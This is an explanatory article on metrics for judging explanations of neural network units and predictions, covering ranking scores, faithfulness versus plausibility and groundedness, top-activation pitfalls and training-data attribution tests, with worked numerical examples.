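# Metrics for explanations of neural networks: retrieval, text quality, semantic similarity and faithfulness

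## What an explanation pipeline produces and what its scores compare

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers stand for. To find out, researchers often use automatic systems that write explanations as text, such as a phrase for what one neuron responds to or a few sentences on why a model gave an answer. Metrics for these explanations are numerical scores of the text's quality. They come from several older fields, including search, machine translation and question answering, and they do not all measure the same thing.

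The most important distinction is between scores that compare an explanation with another text, usually one written by a person, and scores that compare it with what the network does when it runs. In the first kind, the other text, called the reference, is treated as the right answer. If the reference is wrong about the network, an explanation that matches it word for word is wrong too, and comparing the two texts cannot reveal the error.

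### Activations, units and sparse-autoencoder features

An activation is a value, or a vector of values, that a network computes internally for a given input. A language model computes a vector at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. A unit is any part of a network that outputs one number per input. The simplest unit is a single neuron, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also includes directions in activation space, which are weighted sums of neurons. In many image networks, a "neuron" is a channel that produces a grid of values, one per region of the image, and averaging the grid gives the single number.

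Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. The superposition hypothesis offers a reason: a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by assigning them directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites each activation **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, slightly simplified,

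x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f(x) is zero or positive. A sparse-autoencoder feature is one of these F units, and f(x) is its activation. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f values.

For example, suppose two neurons have the values 4 and 3 on some input, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Using (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the activation exactly with feature values of 4 and 3, which sum to 7. Using only (0.8, 0.6) also rebuilds it exactly, with a feature value of 5. The penalty favours the single feature because 5 is less than 7, and an explainer then has one feature to describe instead of two.

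Templeton and colleagues trained three such autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. This fraction is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the variance, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's actual computations.

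*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial activations as sparse sums of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained several kinds of autoencoder on them. Three kinds explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth recovered nearly all of them in one of the two set-ups, but in the other every kind found only the most frequent directions. So a feature may not be a concept that the network uses, even if the feature's description is accurate.

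### From recorded activations to a tested description

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a method that includes most of the stages an explanation pipeline can have. It begins with a probing set, the inputs on which the system records a unit's activations. A pipeline should use one probing set to write a description and another to score it. Oikarinen and colleagues advise this because a description can otherwise score well by fitting accidental features of the images it was based on.

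The next stage is retrieval. Describe-and-Dissect collects the images and image crops on which the unit is most active. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, start the same way and then pass the images to CLIP, a model that maps pictures and texts into one vector space so that matching ones lie close together. The average of the image vectors represents the unit, and 30 images were enough in their experiments. Their system can then assign the unit the nearest label from a preset vocabulary, or no label when none is near enough. It can also return the units closest to a concept that someone types in. A retrieval stage can therefore produce ranked examples, ranked labels or ranked units. A retrieved label may serve as the description, but only if the vocabulary contains a fitting one, and Bai and colleagues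 object that the short labels of a fixed list often fail to capture neurons in the middle layers.

Their own method generates the text instead. A captioning model writes a caption for each retrieved image, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. Neither model has access to the network under study, so their only information about the unit comes from the choice of images.

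A researcher can then compare the candidate explanations with a reference. MILAN, an earlier system by Hernandez and colleagues, was scored this way. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, crowd workers described neurons from the images that activated them most, and the score measured how close the system's text was to theirs. This method is weak because the workers and the system look at the same kind of evidence. If the top images mislead, the reference and the candidate can contain the same mistake.

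The last stage tests the candidate descriptions on the network. Describe-and-Dissect has an image generator draw ten new pictures for each of five candidates, feeds them through the network, and ranks them by the unit's activation. The final score favors candidates whose pictures rank highest, and also takes into account how closely those pictures resemble the original top images. This test can catch a wrong description. If the unit's top images all happen to show grass but the unit responds to something else, new pictures of grass will leave it inactive.

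Pipelines for language models follow the same plan with text. Usually, one language model describes a sparse-autoencoder feature, and a second scores how well the description predicts the feature's activations on held-out examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement. Oikarinen and colleagues fit most scoring methods of this kind into a single formal framework.

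A reader may take a description to cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's behaviour, but predicting activations tests only the first. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was most active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues split this interpretation into two claims and tested each: that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that an intervention on the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. (An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or input, made to see how the output changes.) They tested the first claim with a judge model, a language model that grades texts against written instructions. The judge, Claude 3 Opus, rated from 0 to 3 how well the description matched passages on which the feature was active. A high rating does not rule out that the feature may fail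 to activate on other passages about the bridge. Oikarinen and colleagues also distinguish input-based from output-based explanations, and allow that a unit may need a different description for each.

### A unit, one activation or one prediction

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a terrier "terrier". An explanation could describe what a certain unit responds to across all images, what a layer's activation contains for this one photograph, or why the network chose "terrier" and not "spaniel". These are different things to explain, and each needs different evidence.

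Ground truth exists for a unit when someone chose in advance what it should represent. The usual example is a neuron in a classifier's final layer, which is trained to respond to a named class. Oikarinen and colleagues use these neurons to compare metrics, but caution that they may differ systematically from hidden ones. Artificial test beds offer more control. *FIND* (2023) had language models describe functions instead of neurons, and called the existing methods for checking descriptions "limited and ad-hoc". *SynthSAEBench* (2026) supplies synthetic data in which the true directions and their activations are known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 true directions and states that the ground-truth quality of a sparse autoencoder can be computed only on synthetic models.

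A hidden unit in a real network has no such answer key, and there may be no single correct answer to put in one. Oikarinen and colleagues mention units that respond to several unrelated concepts and units that respond to graphical patterns that no words describe well. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds that description methods assume every neuron has a well-defined function, whereas some neurons may contribute nothing distinctive to the network's decisions. The main argument for scoring a description against activations instead of a reference is that anyone with access to the network can measure a unit's activation on another input, even when no correct description is available.

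An explanation of a single activation is hard to check in a real network. The experimenter knows the input but can't tell from it which parts the network encoded at that layer, or what the network inferred from them. In synthetic data, the experimenter knows the activation's content exactly, having chosen which directions to add together. The list of active sparse-autoencoder features can't serve as an answer key for a real network, because the list is itself an explanation and has its own errors. The same difficulty applies to verbalizers, which are language models that take another model's activations as input and write text about them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) applies this idea to the directions of sparse-autoencoder features.

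For a single prediction, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) writes a metric as a function F(x, y, ε, M) that returns one number for how well the explanation ε represents the reasoning by which model M went from input x to output y. The formula rightly leaves out the correct answer to the task, because the explanation should represent the model's reasoning even when that reasoning is poor. If a network correctly labels a terrier because of the sofa it is lying on, a good explanation would mention the sofa. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that because nobody can look up the reasoning itself, researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models. It calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

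### Faithfulness, plausibility and groundedness

The standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Because "reasoning" is too strong a word for what a unit does, faithfulness for a description of a unit means accuracy about what the unit computes or what the network uses it for.

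An explanation can be convincing or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They suggest this may be the worst case. They also describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works, so an explanation's success with users is not evidence that it is faithful.

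From this they conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure its plausibility and should not be used to test its faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The rule is sound, but it only forbids asking people to judge the explanation itself, such as whether "pets" is a good description of a unit. A test of that description can still ask people whether a photograph shows a pet, because they are labelling the photograph, and the network supplies the activations to compare with their labels.

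Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the process differ, and a verdict of "not faithful" soon stops being informative.

Groundedness is how far retrieved documents support the claims of a text. The term comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using passages fetched by a search system. In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) compute groundedness by having a language model split an answer into statements and decide whether the passages support each one. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total, so an answer with four supported statements out of five gets 0.8. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that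 an answer can perfectly follow a passage that is itself incorrect.

Es and colleagues call their score "faithfulness", but like some other researchers, they use the word differently from Jacovi and Goldberg. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in text generation the word traditionally meant support by the input, while in work on model reasoning it means a match with the process behind the answer. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on summarization, uses the older meaning. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) give the word another meaning, for descriptions of units.

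| Source | What "faithfulness" measures there | A less ambiguous name |
|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and Goldberg | Match between an explanation and the model's reasoning | Faithfulness |
| Es and colleagues | Share of an answer's statements that retrieved passages support | Groundedness |
| *Averaging Bias* | Whether a source document supports every claim in a summary sentence | Groundedness in one document |
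| Puri and colleagues | How far changing a unit's activation can increase output about the described concept | Effect of an intervention |

The numbers in these rows are not comparable. A description can state exactly which inputs activate a unit and still score 0 on Puri and colleagues' measure if changing the unit never makes the model write more about the concept. Es and colleagues' measure depends only on the texts, so an answer can score 1 even if the model produced it from memory without using the passages.

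### A unit that responds to pets

In a toy case from Oikarinen and colleagues, the probing set has six images, and the unit is active (1) on three of them and inactive (0) on the other three.

| Image | 1: dog | 2: cat | 3: dog | 4: bear | 5: monkey | 6: flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By construction the unit detects pets, so this is one of the rare cases with a known answer. Let the reference be "pictures of pets such as dogs and cats", and let a pipeline propose four candidate descriptions, invented here to fail in different ways:

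- A: "images of domestic animals kept as companions"
- B: "pictures of primates such as monkeys and apes"
- C: "pictures of animals"
- D: "pictures of dogs"

Candidate A is right, although it shares almost no words with the reference. B differs from the reference in only three words but is wrong, because the only image it fits is the monkey, which does not activate the unit. C is too broad. It is true of every image that activates the unit, so the error is visible only on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. D is too narrow because it leaves out the cat.

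D also shows that an explanation can be grounded and plausible without being faithful. If the retrieval stage returns only images 1 and 3, "pictures of dogs" is fully grounded in the retrieved evidence, and anyone who sees those two images will find it plausible. It is still unfaithful to the unit, as image 2 alone proves.

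## Ranking metrics for retrieved labels, units and examples

At the retrieval stage, a system scores every candidate in a pool against a query and returns the candidates in order of score. A ranking metric is a number calculated from the positions of the correct candidates, usually called relevant items, in that list. Explanation pipelines use retrieval for three tasks.

| Task | Query | Candidate pool | Relevant items |
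|---|---|---|---|
| Label selection | A unit, represented by its activations on the probing set | The labels in a vocabulary | Labels that correctly state what the unit responds to |
| Unit search | A phrase, or a few sentences about a concept | The units of one or more layers | Units that represent the concept |
| Input selection | A description | A set of images or text passages | Inputs on which the described unit is active |

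For the unit that detects pets, label selection succeeds if "pets" ranks above "animals" and "dogs". Unit search succeeds if this unit appears near the top of the results for "pets". Input selection succeeds if the description puts the two dogs and the cat ahead of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

Input selection is the only task in which an experimenter can get the correct answers from the network itself, by recording which inputs activate the unit. For label selection and unit search, a person or another system has to decide which labels or units are correct, and mistakes in those decisions make the score less reliable.

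### Definitions and a worked case

Each of these metrics runs from 0 to 1, and k is a cut-off chosen by the experimenter.

- Precision at k: the number of relevant items among the first k results, divided by k.
- Recall at k: the number of relevant items among the first k results, divided by the number of relevant items in the whole pool.
- Hit rate at k: the share of queries with at least one relevant item among the first k results.
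- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR): 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant item, averaged over queries.
- Average precision: the precision at the rank of each relevant item, averaged over all relevant items for the query. The mean over queries is mean average precision.
- Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG): a relevant item at rank r contributes its relevance grade divided by log₂(r + 1). The metric is the sum of these contributions divided by the largest sum that any ordering could reach.

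Only nDCG accepts degrees of relevance. For the pet unit, an experimenter could give "pets" a grade of 1 and "dogs" a grade of 0.5.

When every query has exactly one relevant item, recall at k equals the hit rate. *SPENCER* (2025), a paper on code search, defines recall at k this way, as the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top k.

Suppose a system ranks candidate labels for three units. Each unit has one correct label, and these labels are ranked 1, 4 and 20. One of the three is first, so recall at 1 is 0.33. Two are in the first five, so recall at 5 is 0.67. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = 0.43. The discounted gains are 1, 0.43 and 0.23, with a mean of 0.55.

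The same ranks give different numbers if they belong to one query with three correct answers:

| Metric | Three queries, one correct item each | One query, three correct items |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Recall at 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hit rate at 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Average precision | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| nDCG | 0.55 | 0.78 |

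Hit rate and reciprocal rank are perfect in the right-hand column because they ignore everything after the first relevant item. They suit a pipeline that needs one good label but are a poor choice for finding every unit that represents a concept.

The same change in rank also affects the metrics differently. If the label at rank 20 had been at rank 1,000, recall at 5 would not change and mean reciprocal rank would fall only from 0.43 to 0.42. If the label at rank 4 had been at rank 2, mean reciprocal rank would rise to 0.52 and recall at 5 would stay the same.

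### Pool size, distractors and incomplete answer keys

A random ordering puts the correct item in the first five with probability 5/N, where N is the size of the pool. Its expected reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / N. With one correct item per query, chance levels for two pool sizes are:

| Candidates | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Mean reciprocal rank | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
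| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.12 |

The scores in the worked case are therefore hard to interpret without the pool size. Rank 20 is the worst possible result among 20 candidates, but it is in the top 2% of 1,000. The mean gain of 0.55 is also less impressive with 20 candidates, because random ordering already averages 0.35.

The expected average precision of a random ranking is roughly the share of relevant items when the pool is large, and somewhat higher when it is small. For the pet unit, with three relevant images out of six, random orderings average 0.645. Suppose the too-narrow description "pictures of dogs" ranks the images as dog, dog, bear, cat, monkey, flamingo. Its average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92, and its precision at 2 is perfect, although the description wrongly leaves out cats.

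Two pools of equal size can still differ in difficulty. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives an example with the query "Book a flight to Montreal tomorrow." A flight to Toronto and a hotel in Montreal rank first and second, and the correct flight ranks third, so recall at 1 is 0 and the reciprocal rank is 0.33. The two wrong candidates are hard distractors because they resemble the correct one. If the other candidates had all been easy distractors, such as recipes, the same system would almost certainly have ranked the correct flight first.

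For the pet unit, "dogs", "farm animals" and "wild animals" are hard distractors, while "bridges" and "spreadsheets" are easy. Most random nouns are easy distractors, so a high score on a vocabulary of them shows that the system found the right general area, but perhaps nothing more specific. Experimenters can also remove accidental clues. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which tests document retrieval, ranks each correct document among candidates of matching length, so a method can't find it by length alone.

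Errors in the answer key can also lower a score. For the pet unit, a system might return "domestic animals", "companion animals" and "pets", in that order. If the key contains only "pets", the system gets a recall at 1 of 0 and a reciprocal rank of 0.33. If the key accepts all three labels, the same output gets a precision at 3 of 1 and a reciprocal rank of 1. Adding synonyms to the key helps but requires judgement, because "domestic animals" also covers cows, and the probing set of six images has no cow to test whether the unit responds to them.

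Unit search has the same problem in reverse, since several units may share one concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) allows for this by matching an annotated concept either to one sparse-autoencoder feature or to a small group of them. The top-ranked match can still be poor, because a ranking puts some candidate first even when none fits well. In that paper, the four images that most activated the feature matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, which suggests that the feature does not separate the ball from its usual surroundings.

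### Label accuracy on output units

The clearest answer key for label selection comes from a classifier's output units, because each one has a class name. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used this key to measure label accuracy. Their method works in three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each label in a vocabulary fits each image in the probing set.
2. The system records the unit's activation on each image.
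3. A similarity function compares the two sets of numbers, and the best-matching label becomes the unit's label.

The best of the four functions tested uses the 100 images that activate the unit most. It favours labels to which CLIP assigns a high probability for those images and penalises labels that would fit many other units just as well.

The main test used ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. The vocabulary was the list of class names. With ImageNet's validation images as the probing set, the method gave exactly the right name to 95.0% of the output units, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. This top-1 accuracy equals recall at 1 because each unit has one correct label.

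Accuracy depended heavily on the probing images and the similarity measure. It fell to 46.2% when the images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures with no dogs or birds, though the method still named 46 of 118 dog-breed units correctly. With the ImageNet images but plain cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two vectors) in the third step, accuracy was 15.9%.

Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy only on units whose exact label was in the vocabulary. In a second test, on a scene classifier with 365 output units, this left 267. CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% of them correctly, and an older method, Network Dissection, 44%. The restriction is fair for comparing two methods that choose from the same vocabulary. But CLIP-Dissect would correctly label only about 42% of all 365 units, because the vocabulary doesn't contain the right label for the other 98.

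These accuracies do not apply to hidden units. The vocabulary in the ImageNet test contained every output unit's exact name, but hidden units have no class name and may not respond to any one nameable thing. In early layers, Oikarinen and Weng found that the method gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue, and that it entirely missed the function of a unit for white backgrounds. They had also chosen their similarity function by its results on output units, and a different one could work better for hidden units.

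For hidden units, two evaluators therefore each judged 500 labels against the ten images that activated each unit most. They scored a match as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and a mismatch as 0. The average was 0.655, with layer averages from 0.41 to 0.815. In a later crowdsourced study, the labels averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while labels drawn at random averaged 2.61. The method clearly beats chance, but the raters were lenient, given how highly they scored random labels. Both studies compared labels with the top ten images only, so a label could score well and still be wrong about everything else that activates the unit.

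### Searching for units by text

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) report ranking scores for unit search. They searched for neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, using a second model whose sparse-autoencoder features already had descriptions. They ran 500,000 text sequences through both models and computed a mapping between the two sets of activations.

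To build each query, they had a language model write 20 sentences from a Llama neuron's existing description. They then averaged the second model's feature activations on those sentences, and the mapping converted this average into a ranking of Llama neurons. The relevant item was the neuron whose description the language model had used.

The best mapping, which only rotates or reflects the activation space, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97. A simplified version of SemanticLens reached 0.80 and linear regression 0.03. A correct neuron ranked second or lower scores at most 0.5, so a mean of 0.97 implies that at least 93% of the neurons ranked first.

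The test was easier than an open search, however, because it covered only 454 neurons that had passed two filters. Each neuron's description had to predict its activations well, and sentences written from that description had to activate that neuron most. The reported chance level of 0.015 matches 454 candidates, which suggests that only these neurons competed. For the whole layer, which has more than 12,000 neurons, chance would be below 0.001. The experiment shows that the mapping preserves a concept when a well-described neuron for it exists, but not that it does so for any concept a user might type in.

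Ranks also don't show how close the scores were. Puri and colleagues converted the similarity scores into probabilities and averaged the probability of the correct neuron. This average was 0.92 for the best mapping and 0.05 for the simplified SemanticLens, even though the latter had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.80. Its correct neurons were therefore often ranked first by a narrow margin.

Tied scores also need a rule. The formula in *Atlas-Alignment* counts only competitors with a strictly higher score, so a system that gave every neuron the same score would get a perfect 1. Exact ties are unlikely among the similarity scores used there, but common when the candidates are sparse-autoencoder features, because inactive features all have a value of exactly zero. Counting half of the tied competitors as higher avoids the problem.

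The same work includes an input-selection test with a much larger pool. For 100 random features of the second model, the system ranked 500,000 sequences by the mapped feature's activations in the other model. The relevant items were the sequences that activated the original feature. With the best mapping, average precision ranged from 0.36 to 0.49 across models and layers, compared with a chance level of 0.046. Another common metric, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the probability that a random relevant item ranks above a random irrelevant one, and its chance level is 0.5. On GPT-2, two mappings had similar AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.79, but their average precisions were 0.36 and 0.19. When relevant items are rare, average precision is more informative for someone who reads only the top of the list.

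*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool that compares a typed query with the written explanations of features. It covers 26 layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features each, or 425,984 in all. If only one feature were correct, a random list of five would contain it about once in 85,000 searches. Li and colleagues evaluated the tool with two usage scenarios and a user study. They point out that a query such as "interest" could mean a financial rate, a hobby or attention, so anyone writing an answer key would first have to choose a meaning.

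Matching a query to explanations compares text with text. If a feature's explanation wrongly mentions chess, a search for "chess" may return that feature first even though retrieval is working as designed. The tool therefore also lets users test a feature on their own inputs and change its activation to see how the output changes.

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) goes further and judges the features it finds by their effect on generated images. It searches a sparse autoencoder on SDXL, a text-to-image model. It ranks each feature by how much larger its share of the total activation is on image regions showing the concept than on regions showing other concepts. It then keeps the smallest set, up to 64 features, that lets a simple classifier tell regions with the concept from regions without it nearly as well as the full set does. Finally, it generates images to test whether the selected features can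 remove the concept from pictures that would otherwise contain it and insert it into pictures that would not.

Baker argues that this is how interpretable features should be judged, and that classification accuracy is only a heuristic for finding them. The argument is convincing for people who want to control a model's output. The test also removes the need to list the correct features in advance. But it would count a feature as a failure if the feature reliably indicates that a concept is present but has little effect on the output.

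### Mean similarity of the top results

Some papers report the average similarity between a query and its first k results. This average does not measure accuracy, because the calculation doesn't use correct answers. Five wrong results that resemble the query score higher than five correct results worded differently. A unit that responds to nothing describable still has five nearest labels, so a mean similarity can be calculated for it too.

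In *MTRACE*, Bakkali and Mudet built a question-answering system on French and English Wikipedia passages and compared embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. In one test, they used each passage as a query to an index that included that passage. The first result was therefore always the query itself, with a cosine similarity of 1, which raised the mean similarity of the top five results. That mean was 0.9134 for the best model and 0.7222 for the weakest. Without the self-match, the other four results average 0.892 and 0.653.

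Bakkali and Mudet acknowledge that the self-match inflates the values but argue that comparisons between models remain valid because the shift is the same for all. The self-match preserves the order of the models but changes the gaps between them. It adds 0.02 to the best score and 0.07 to the weakest, which shrinks the difference from 0.24 to 0.19.

The scale also depends on the model that computes the similarity. In another test, four models re-scored the same ten candidate passages for each of 50 questions. The mean similarity of the top five was 0.86 with one model and 0.57 with another. Neither figure measures how many of the passages were relevant.

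The metric can penalise a technique for finding relevant passages that use different words from the question. Bakkali and Mudet tried to find such passages by having a language model rephrase each question, searching with every version and merging the results. The merged lists scored lower with all four models, partly because the score compared every passage with the original wording. Measuring recall against human relevance labels would show whether the merged lists contained more relevant passages, but they left this to future work.

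### Selecting only the strongest examples

Many explainers are given only the inputs that activate a unit most. If at least k inputs activate the unit, the top k all do, so precision at k is 1 by construction and does not show that the selection is unrepresentative.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading such a selection can be. They studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs in a collection of Quora questions, described dated historical events in a set of Wikipedia passages, and described people taking out or handing over objects in novels. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing description of the neuron.

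To test how general the effect was, annotators looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-activating or random. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten groups, compared with 14% of the random groups. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. However, random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases. A clear theme among the top ten examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special meaning.

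Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations: each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things, and people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. They recommend testing a description on several datasets. The sample of neurons was small and the model is old, but the first two explanations don't depend on anything specific to BERT.

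Metrics computed on a unit's top images don't test its label on other datasets or at weaker activations. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of a unit's activations. The labels mostly fitted the top 0.1%, but many images in the wider ranges showed different concepts only slightly related to the label. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, because if only 0.1% of the images show a concept, at least nine tenths of the top 1% must show something else, even for a unit that detects the concept perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the top images are a poor guide to the unit's behaviour at lower activations, but it can't show how many labels were wrong.

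Recent systems still rely on top-activating examples. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to test its ideas about a unit, but its prompt presents the top-activating examples as "primary evidence" and lets the agent answer without any experiment if they seem decisive.

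## Whether retrieved evidence was used by the network

Some systems explain an output by pointing to a text, such as a training passage from which the model may have learned the answer or a document in its prompt. Such an explanation implies that the text both supports the output and affected it. Anyone can check the support by reading the text and the output, but checking the effect requires an experiment on the model. A document that supports an answer can have no effect on it, and a model can learn an answer from passages that never state it.

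*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a language model's output and its full training data of several trillion tokens. A match proves that the training data contains the phrase, but the model might have written the same thing without the matching document, especially if thousands of others contain the phrase.

### Fact tracing

Fact tracing means finding the training passages that taught a model a particular fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first quantitative benchmark for it. The benchmark treats passages that state the fact as relevant and scores retrieval by recall at 10 and mean reciprocal rank.

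Researchers usually cannot know where a model learned something. Akyürek and colleagues therefore further trained an existing model, mT5-base, on about 1.5 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia text. They kept only the facts that the model got wrong before this training and answered correctly afterwards. The model presumably learned these facts from the new examples, so every example that states a given fact counts as a correct result for it.

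They compared three kinds of method. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. It needs no access to the model. An embedding method compares the model's internal vectors for the passage and the query. TracIn, a gradient method, compares the changes that training on each would make to the model's parameters. If the two changes point in the same direction, a training step on the passage also reduces the model's error on the query, and the passage gets a high score.

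BM25 had a higher reciprocal rank (0.78) than the best combination of the other two methods (0.68), and both had a recall at 10 of about 0.61. The gradient method was too slow to score every passage, so the methods other than BM25 ranked only a small pool for each query: all the correct passages, BM25's top 100, 100 passages with the same answer and 100 random ones. Their scores are therefore upper bounds, while BM25's is exact.

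TracIn did better than BM25 on invented facts. Akyürek and colleagues gave each made-up entity several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that queries and passages shared fewer words. On average, 99.5% of TracIn's first ten results were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's. BM25's lead on real facts therefore seems to depend on shared wording.

### Two measures of influence

The scores above only measure whether a method finds passages that state the fact. To measure influence, an experimenter has to change the training and see whether the output changes.

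Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduce the tail-patch score in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They train the finished model for one more step on one retrieved passage and record the change in the probability of the answer. If the probability rises from 0.300 to 0.309, the passage scores +0.9 percentage points. They average the scores over the top ten passages for each query, and then over all queries.

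The test takes little compute, but it measures what the model would learn from a passage now. If the model learned the fact from a passage early in training, training on that passage again may add little. The test also favours gradient methods, because comparing two gradients is itself a way to estimate the effect of one training step.

The linear datamodeling score uses full retraining. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define it in four steps:

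1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, S₁ to S_m, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output f(S) for the query, such as the probability of the answer.
3. Predict each output as g(S), the sum of the scores that the attribution method gave to the passages in S.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the actual and predicted outputs.

The result is 1 if the method predicts the right order and about 0 if its predictions are unrelated to the outcomes. Suppose a method gives passages A, B, C and D the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0:

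| Passages kept | Predicted output (sum of scores) | Probability of the answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.50 |
| B and D | 3 | 0.60 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.20 |

The method puts the second and third subsets in the wrong order, which gives a score of 0.8.

Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets to average out the randomness of training, so a single evaluation needed 500 models. Training that many large language models is infeasible. For these models, the software library *Bergson* (2026) provides a substitute test that measures how well a method retrieves passages that logically entail a fact.

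The score also assumes that the effects of passages add up. Suppose passages A and B state the same fact, and the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 if it has seen either one and 0.1 if it has seen neither. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, but removing both lowers the probability to 0.1. No fixed pair of scores can reproduce this pattern when added. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) also objects that summing individual scores can discard joint effects, and instead predicts the outcome for each subset directly.

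### Supporting passages and influential passages

Chang and colleagues measured support and influence on an 8-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 160 billion tokens of web text and tested on 5,415 facts. Their gradient method, TrackStar, scales every gradient to the same length and gives less weight to components that many queries share. They compared it with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that turns texts into vectors for search. One test searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with annotated facts. The other searched all 365 million training passages and used a language model to label which ones support each fact.

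| Method | Reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | Reciprocal rank, training data | Tail-patch, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

TrackStar retrieved more influential passages than the search methods did, although the search methods were better at finding passages that supported the fact. The Wikipedia sentences annotated as stating the fact had a tail-patch score of only +0.52%, so even a perfect list of supporting sentences would have scored lower on influence than TrackStar's results.

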